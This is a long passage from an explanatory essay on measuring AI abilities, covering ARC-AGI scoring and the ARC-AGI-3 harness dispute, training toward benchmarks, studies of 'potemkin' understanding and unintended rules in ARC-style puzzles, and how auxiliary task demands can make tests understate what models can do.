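| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | | 91.25% |

The two 2026 model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the 2024 contest score comes from ARC Prize (2024). In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the last ARC-AGI-2 contest and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

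Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware, so they are not directly comparable with the large commercial models. The system that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* had four graphics processors and twelve hours. It reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier.

People do very well on these puzzles, but the common claim that humans can solve 100% of them can be misleading. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it, so an average person would score lower. A system built on GPT-5.2 reached 75% on the public tasks in December 2025, which The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI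 optimization* (2025) described as well above human level.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to find the information that a grid puzzle would provide. Each item is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell, and isn't told what the controls do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

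The foundation set up its own game studio to make these games. Designers could not use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Outside the introductory levels, random play had to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers also checked each pair of games for novelty by asking whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This check is lenient, because two games with identical shortest solutions would only just reach the 50% threshold. The designers made the 110 private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

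The score depends on how many actions a player needs, exploration included. For level l, let a be the number of actions the AI system took and h the human baseline. The score for that level is

Sₗ = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. A system that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the system finishes the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of

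(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The benchmark score is the average over all games. The foundation calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency. (The text of the paper limits a level to 115%, but the printed equation squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. The second fraction keeps a game's total from going over 100% in either case.)

For example, suppose a system finishes three levels of a five-level game. It uses as many actions as people do on the first level and twice as many on the next two. The first fraction is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15, or 15%, and the second is 6/15, or 40%. The score is the lower of the two, 15%.

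Ten members of the public tried each game, without preparation, at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, the foundation ranks the players who finished it by number of actions and uses the middle player's count as the baseline. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on games chosen because people could complete them. Someone who matched the baseline on three levels out of five and then gave up would score 40%.

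At launch no leading model reached 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 had 0.20%.

### The dispute over the harness

These scores came from a deliberately minimal test setup. The models had no tools, and each got the same short prompt saying that it was playing a game and should try to win. After each move, the model kept the text of its reply but not the private reasoning behind it.

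In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI found these scores odd because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. Staff reviewed the attempts and traced much of the trouble to two features of the harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

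OpenAI changed both. The model kept its reasoning between moves, and a summary replaced the history when it grew too long. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. Because the formula squares efficiency, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency on the same levels would by itself triple a score, but GPT-5.6 also got further. It finished all six levels of a game in which it had never passed the first. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester had scored 48%.

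OpenAI argues that a score always measures a model together with its settings, and that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. At launch, the foundation had instead wanted to compare all models under identical conditions. It worried that scores obtained with a cleverer harness would measure the skill of the harness's designers. As evidence, it cited a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three public games. With that harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

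The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses tuned to particular games, but a weak one against OpenAI's two changes, which contain no strategy for any game and which OpenAI already uses in its ordinary products.

The foundation has since moved some way towards OpenAI. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it published results from its standard harness and from a "provider adapter", which keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. These are the scores on the semi-private games, the 55 that the foundation uses for testing commercial models, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

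| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter, but without it the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. A plausible explanation is that when private reasoning is off, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, GPT-6 could work out the games with or without the adapter, and the standard harness added the auxiliary demand of deciding at each move what to write down for later.

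ARC Prize now says the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, and the foundation still thinks a future general intelligence should succeed there. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next. A harness that also lets the model write and run code gives it a tool the human testers didn't have.

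The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. GPT-6.2 scores 100% with its adapter, while the foundation's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% with an adapter to 49.8% without one.

In its adapter run at maximum effort, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually uses about as many actions as people do. The foundation had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games.

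The foundation still declined to call the model a general intelligence. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games are small, with fixed goals and rules that never vary by chance. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that GPT-6 can learn an unfamiliar system by experimenting with it, but weaker evidence about how it does so. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a person and a model may need similar numbers of actions without forming the same concepts or revising the same hypotheses.

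### Training for the test

Chollet's argument applies to his own ARC tests, because developers can train a model to be skilled at coloured-grid puzzles just as they can at chess. They can have a model generate new ARC tasks and attempt them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the working that succeeded. Repeating this process yields millions of examples. These can prepare the model for the private tasks without matching any of them, provided they cover the possible rules so densely that little is left to work out during the test.

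The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 received a task as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the codes ARC uses. This shows that ARC material was well represented in the training data. It doesn't show how much that training raised the model's scores, because knowing the colour codes isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

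A model can do well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shows much the same pattern. One would expect this gap if some of the models' skill with grids came from practice on grids. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and ARC Prize does not list the harness beside each score, so the comparison is only rough.

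It is harder to say whether the same thing has happened to ARC-AGI-3. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months, during which developers could have generated similar games to train on. Memorising the 25 public games would not have been enough, because the private ones are too different. There are also signs of a more general ability. The business professor Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. However, that data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

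The best time to test for learning is just after a new kind of problem comes out, before anyone has trained for it. The harness compromised part of that measurement for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and if it reports results with both kinds of harness from the first day, the launch scores should be easier to interpret.

### Help from the harness

People can also put knowledge into a system without training the model. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. In Chollet's formula, the whole solution counts as part of P.

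*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The harness scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models. With GPT-5.6 it scored 95.35%, compared with OpenAI's 38.3%. NVIDIA reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

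In both cases the model's weights stayed the same, so the models must already have had much of the needed ability. The designers added a method, which was to form a hypothesis, write it down precisely and try to refute it. A person taking the test has to supply that method themselves. The scores therefore measure the model combined with the designers' method, and the public games are a poor place to measure that combination because the designers could look at them. Zeng and colleagues also took every game that scored below 80, reran it with another model or setting, and kept the better result, which favours lucky runs.

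Testing on private games addresses part of this objection. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% on games that its designers had never seen, so their system must have contained more than solutions to particular games. It could still have contained a lot of advice about games of this type. Frieder's entry in the same contest, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, was instructed to test hypotheses in short bursts of actions and to keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Its designers did not train it on the test games, and Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

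Methods can also move from the harness into the model. People outside OpenAI first prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do so. The foundation expects the best harness ideas to end up inside models too. It is probably more useful to ask whether a method's developers had this test in mind than whether the method is part of the model or the harness.

### Training that the score leaves out

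ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions from the first move of a game. This count excludes what the model learned in training and how much it thinks between moves. Chollet's formula includes training in the denominator, either as priors (P) if the starting point is the finished model or as experience (E) if it is an untrained network. ARC-AGI-3 relies on novel games to make earlier training irrelevant, which works only to the extent that the games are new to the model.

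The score also leaves out computing. GPT-6's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they won. These prices will change, and a low cost isn't the same as intelligence, but the comparison shows that two players who make the same number of moves can differ widely in cost.

The objection also applies to people. An adult test-taker has had decades of practice with objects, tools and probably video games, and the score leaves that out as well. The score is a fair measure of how much exploration a trained model and an experienced adult each need in a new game, but for both it is an incomplete measure of intelligence in Chollet's full sense.

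Some researchers get closer to the full definition by restricting what a system can learn beforehand. CompressARC, which took third place in the foundation's 2025 paper awards, learns only from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize reports that it scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. The network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

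Vakde argues that ARC is still unsolved for this kind of learning. By December 2026, a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 contest winner's score but far below the 95.8% that GPT-6.2 gets after training on vastly more data.

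## When a model answers correctly, has it grasped the concept?

ARC scores count correct grids but don't show whether the solver found the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Exams have the same limitation, but teachers rarely worry about it because a student who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions about a concept has usually understood it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why a few correct answers are good evidence of understanding in people, and whether the same is true for language models.

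### Why a short exam works for people

In this account, a concept is a set of rules for telling examples from non-examples. A haiku, for instance, is a three-line poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each relevant string, here each poem, as valid (1) or invalid (0), and the one correct interpretation is f*.

An exam can test whether a student understands haiku without covering every possible poem, because people interpret the concept in only a small number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone set. If a person's interpretation agrees with the correct one on the whole set, it agrees on every other poem too.

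As an illustration, suppose that the first three rules in this table are the only ones that people ever use.

| Rule the solver uses | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem with no full stop a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 syllables (correct) | No | Yes |
| 5-8-5 syllables | Yes | No |
| Any three short lines | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5 syllables and a final full stop | No | No |

The question about the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself because a person who answers "no" must have the correct rule. A model with the strange rule in the last row would also answer "no", but it would then reject a real haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages, and call each question such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

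If models misunderstand a concept in the same ways people do, an exam written for people also tests whether a model understands it. If models misunderstand it in other ways, they may pass the exam without understanding the concept. A high score then still predicts high scores on similar questions, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

An exam can work for models even if they don't misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways people do, as long as every misinterpretation found in models produces a wrong answer to at least one question. A potemkin, in which a model passes the exam despite misinterpreting the concept, therefore discredits that set of questions, not testing in general. The framework also treats any error as a sign of a different interpretation, even though a person who knows the rule for haiku can still miscount syllables.

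### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the first sign that a model understood a concept. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had correctly defined.

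| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate: write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row has two different figures because the researchers doubled the error rate on the classification questions. Guessing gets half of those questions right, so doubling the rate makes 1 mean chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but the post then mistakenly halves all three rates.

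The post's better objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give the combinations of answers they found, but they support this with selected examples and didn't test people. The tasks also varied a lot in what they required besides understanding the concept. One game-theory task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses). Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed no generation tasks about psychological biases.

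Their best example needs no outside standard of difficulty because the model contradicts itself. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. To test for such contradictions systematically, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation to classify what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so at most 2% of the time. Consistent models can still be wrong, however, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the generation tasks. When models had to grade their own answers to new questions, o3-mini gave an unexpected grade a third of the time.

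Asking for one definition may be too short a test, so the researchers simulated longer ones that also required several correct classifications. They found that passing these was only slightly better evidence of understanding. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

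### Right answers from unintended rules

A model learns what a haiku is during training, but in an ARC puzzle it has to work out the rule from a few examples, and more than one rule may fit. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied which rules models find. It used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-style puzzles about 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 tasks in total. The designers meant them to be easy for people.

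Three models from 2025 had to give an output grid and a rule in plain language. People in the 2023 study, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0% of the grids right. With the grids written as digits, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2%, or 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format count.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and wrong. An intended rule captures the designer's idea, an unintended one fits the examples in some other way, and a wrong one doesn't fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of researchers agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The next table covers only correct grids, from runs in which the models could use Python.

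| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Without code, o3's share of intended rules was 68.4%. Of the human rules that the team could classify, 91.1% were intended, but nearly a fifth of all human rules were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended or wrong, people's share of unintended or wrong rules would be 26%, about the same as o3's 27% and higher than Claude's 19%. That is unlikely, so people probably did use the intended rules more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

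One of Claude's rules shows what "unintended" means. The input is a row of coloured squares, and the output is the square in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Three made-up rows show when this works:

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6 |
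| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

The last row has the same colours as the one above it in a different order, and Claude's rule picks the wrong square. The code numbers are supposed to be arbitrary labels. On the real test row, Claude's rule happened to give the right answer, so it counted as a success in the accuracy score. Adding more test grids doesn't always reveal such a rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by how sparsely it filled its bounding box, which would have worked on all the test grids.

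People given rows of digits might use number shortcuts too, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that this is untested. They did test whether the digits matter to a model, by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "&" and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model may have been using number shortcuts, or it may just have had more practice with digits. Either way, some of its score depended on labels that shouldn't matter, though it kept most of its accuracy.

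When the models saw images instead of digits, accuracy had the opposite fault. Combining the rules that came with right and wrong grids gives these totals for o3:

| Input to o3 | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.1% | 55% |
| Images | 5.6% | 30% |
| Images, with code | 29.2% | 40% |

When o3 had to look at pictures, it lost nearly all of its accuracy, but the share of its rules that were correct fell by only a little under half. The models often got the grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place, so they could find the rule and still produce the wrong grid.

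### Does the stated rule show how a model solved the puzzle?

A model might find a grid in one way and then make up a plausible rule to go with it. To test for this, the researchers checked whether each stated rule would produce the model's grid, whether or not that grid was correct. With digits, the rule did so in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model.

The match between o3's stated rules and its grids is weak evidence that it used those rules when the intended and unintended rules produce the same grid, and stronger evidence when they produce different ones. In the runs with digits and code, 52% of o3's wrong grids, or about one task in eight, came with an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. Because o3's rules nearly always matched its grids, most of these rules had apparently led it to the wrong answer. A rule made up afterwards would have had to fit both the examples and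 the wrong grid. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how o3 worked, though evidence from a model's internal activity would be more direct.

A single stated rule is still poor evidence of what a model can do. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, the overall percentages barely changed, but only 54% to 56% of the tasks got the same type of rule all three times. Across four settings with digits, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 85.8% of the 480 tasks, so it could usually find that rule but didn't reliably choose it.

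Researchers can also look for unintended rules without asking the model to state any. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand for ambiguity, so unclear puzzles probably don't explain much of the gap. Mistakes in filling in the grids might explain it, and the test can't distinguish these from a wrong rule. The eight models averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ones, which have been public since 2023. The new puzzles may be harder, or the models may have trained on the old ones.

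### Five probes of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the potemkin study's method to 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A model sees the usual examples and then, in separate conversations, has to use the rule in five ways:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
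- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** work back from an output grid to an input that would produce it.

Programs check every answer, so nobody has to judge a rule written in words. The team tested five models that were current in early 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort. It also wrote 50 new puzzles by hand.

| Model | Public puzzles: ordinary accuracy | Public: all five probes | New puzzles: ordinary accuracy | New: all five probes |
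|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

On the public puzzles, the models' scores fell by 25 to 52 percentage points when they had to pass all five probes. Kimi had the lowest ordinary accuracy, but it passed all five about as often as Claude and nearly twice as often as MiniMax. The probes therefore measure something that ordinary accuracy does not.

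The 1% to 8% figures on new puzzles are harder to interpret. Ordinary accuracy was also much lower on these puzzles, so they were more difficult, less familiar or both. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts (two at each of 50 puzzles), and the 95% interval for Claude's 8% is 4% to 15%.

### How much of the fall is inconsistency?

Passing every probe is a strict standard. If a model passes each of five probes 85% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will pass all five with probability

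0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

A model's score can drop by 41 points when it must pass all five probes of a puzzle, even if it does equally well on each probe. GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on the separate probes of the public puzzles. If its results on the probes were independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles. It passed all five on 46.6%, because a puzzle that is easy on one probe tends to be easy on the others. The drop from ordinary accuracy is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model's answers conflict.

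To separate the two effects, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and compared five different probes with five attempts at the same probe. The different probes exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated ones in 20.2%. Varying the probe found more failures, but repetition alone would have found most of them. Without the generation probe, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So on these puzzles, many of the failures were on things GPT-5.4 could usually do.

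In their other check, the researchers took each model-written program that worked on the puzzle's original grids and compared its results with the same model's answers to the classification, generation and inversion probes. On the public puzzles, the programs agreed with 99.1% of the models' correct answers but only 21.1% of their incorrect ones. The researchers regard this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

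The 21.1% is less informative than it looks, because any wrong answer must disagree with a program that gets the question right. A more useful measure is how often a model answered wrongly after writing a working program. According to the paper's counts, this happened in about 7% of classification judgements, 16% of generation answers and 10% of inversions. Some of those programs had faults that showed up only on new grids. Excluding wrong answers that agreed with their programs, about 7% of all answers were both wrong and in conflict with the model's own program, so these contradictions are much rarer than the headline figure suggests.

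These mistakes may not be failures of understanding either. A computer runs the program without errors, but a model that judges or draws a grid itself has to keep track of every cell, so it could know the rule and still make mistakes, much as o3 did with images.

### Effort, human baselines and ambiguous rules

More reasoning would probably reduce the slips. Turning off Claude's reasoning in PotARCin lowered the share of public puzzles on which it passed every probe from 37.6% to 21.8%. PotARCin didn't run the models at high effort, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

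Extra reasoning effort had a less encouraging effect in the ConceptARC study. When the grids were written as digits and o3 could not use code, going from low to medium effort raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%. But the share of all tasks for which it gave the intended rule rose only from about 54% to 55%. About 5.4 of the 8.8 points gained in accuracy came from tasks where o3 produced the correct grid but gave an unintended or wrong rule.

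Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these experiments, and they may do better on every probe. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic evaluations trail the best available models and settings, warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Only rerunning the tests would show whether a newer model passes them.

PotARCin has no proper human baseline. The team gave each new puzzle to at least one member who hadn't written it, and kept the puzzle if someone got the ordinary answer right. They didn't record how often people solved the puzzles, and they didn't give people the five probes. People also make slips, and many can't write a program, so an average person might do badly on the full set. Without human scores, the results can't show that models are less consistent than people.

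The examples may also fit more than one rule. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey square, and its position decides the colour of the row. An older generator of ARC grids extends this rule to wider grids by dividing them into three regions. This extension fits the examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. When the researchers tested the models' programs on grids from the older generator, only about 3% passed, so the researchers kept their new grids close to the originals. Even so, a pair of grids that PotARCin counts as breaking the rule may follow another rule that fits the examples equally well.

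In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they note that patterns people would miss can be valuable in fields such as protein research. Whether such a rule is a fault depends on what someone wants to claim. Claude's rule for finding the middle square gave the right answer, but it is evidence that Claude wasn't reasoning about position. For someone who only needs the right square, the rule matters if the colours might come in a different order next time.

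## When does a test understate what a model can do?

The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that infants younger than about nine months don't know that an object still exists once it is out of sight. His evidence was that they don't search for a toy covered with a cloth. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell explains that many later psychologists disagreed because an infant also has to remember the toy and coordinate several movements to find it. An infant who knows that the toy still exists will fail the test if they can't do both.

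In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided these auxiliary demands by measuring how long infants looked at events. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing up and hide a box. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or kept going, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer when the screen kept going, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there.

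Language models can fail for similar reasons. For example, o3 sometimes produced the right rule but the wrong grid when it was given ConceptARC puzzles as images.

### Passing and failing need different controls

A researcher has to rule out auxiliary demands before concluding that a model lacks an ability, just as they have to rule out shortcuts before concluding that it has one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always means a missing ability. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), contrasts this kind of mistake with the more familiar one of seeing human qualities in a machine too readily. It uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a human form, or for demanding a standard that people wouldn't meet either.

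A little probability shows why the same test can be good evidence in one direction and poor evidence in the other. Let s be the chance that a system without the ability passes anyway, by a shortcut or by luck. Let a be the chance that a system with the ability fails because of an auxiliary demand. A pass is then (1 − a)/s times as likely from a system that has the ability as from one that lacks it. A failure is (1 − s)/a times as likely from a system that lacks the ability as from one that has it. Here are two invented tests:

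| Test | s | a | Strength of a pass | Strength of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding, with few shortcuts | 5% | 60% | 8 | 1.6 |
| Easy choice between two answers | 50% | 2% | 2 | 25 |

Piaget's test resembles the first row. An infant who finds the toy very probably knew it was there, but not searching is only weak evidence that an infant didn't know. Removing an auxiliary demand makes a test easier to take and lowers a, but it often raises s by introducing a shortcut.

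### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

Language models allow a measurement that works rather like the infants' looking times. A model's basic operation is to assign a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Researchers can test a model's grammar without asking it anything. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) used pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In another version of the test, the model was shown both sentences and asked to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was better English. To pass that version, it also had to understand the question, compare the sentences and answer with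 the right number.

Hu and Levy tried both methods on 735 sentence pairs with six models, the largest of them early versions of GPT-3.5. Across these and their other tasks, comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best score. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. But comparing probabilities can apparently understate what a model can do, too. In a small trial with Chinese sentences, GPT-3.5 was right 60% of the time by its probabilities and 80% when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that the model needed to see some Chinese before it could score a sentence properly.

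Younger children's failures are harder to interpret because younger children cope worse with auxiliary demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether the same is true of weaker models. They tested four abilities in 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. One of their problems says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Under the more demanding method, a model had to write the price of the coat ($1.50), while under the less demanding one it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting wrong one.

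For the three tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the gap between methods in log odds:

gap = log(pₑ/(1 − pₑ)) − log(p_d/(1 − p_d))

where pₑ is accuracy with the easier method and p_d is accuracy with the demanding one. This scale stretches differences near 100%, so the gap doesn't shrink merely because both scores are high. It was significantly larger for smaller models in analogies (p = 0.009) and grammar (p = 0.046). Word prediction, which they measured directly in log probabilities, showed the same pattern (p = 0.005). In problems like the one about the coat, the trend was not significant. There was also an exception among the models, since the gap hardly changed with size in one family, Pythia.

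Hu and Frank then followed the model OLMo 7B through its training. The model scored well with the easier methods earlier than with the demanding ones. The point in training at which an ability appears to "emerge" therefore depends on the test.

Reasoning models often score higher when they have more room to work. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, did not accept that a language model can know more than it shows. He argued in 2023 that a person can recover from a grammatical slip given more time, while for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". That was a reasonable description of a model that had to answer at once, but not of reasoning models.

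A better objection is that a model's probabilities show only that it contains some information, which it may be unable to use in an answer. The prompted score is the relevant one for someone who wants a grammar checker. Outsiders also often can't measure a model's probabilities because companies don't give them access. OpenAI withdrew some of that access two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. The models in both studies are now old and mostly small, so the size of the gap between their probability scores and prompted scores is weak evidence about current models.

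### Giving people and models the same test

Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that to compare people and machines fairly, researchers should match the test conditions. They can limit the machine in the way people are limited, or limit people in the way the machine is. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues use a case study of vision to show how a human point of view can distort the interpretation of a machine's results.

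Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023) describes a clear case of unequal conditions. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", the solver has to match "are" with "keys" across the words in between. Models had done badly on sentences with several layers of nesting, and people had done better, but only the people had received practice before the test. The models did far better when Lampinen added some practice to their prompts. The harness in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute was unequal in a similar way, because only the human players could remember their earlier thoughts.

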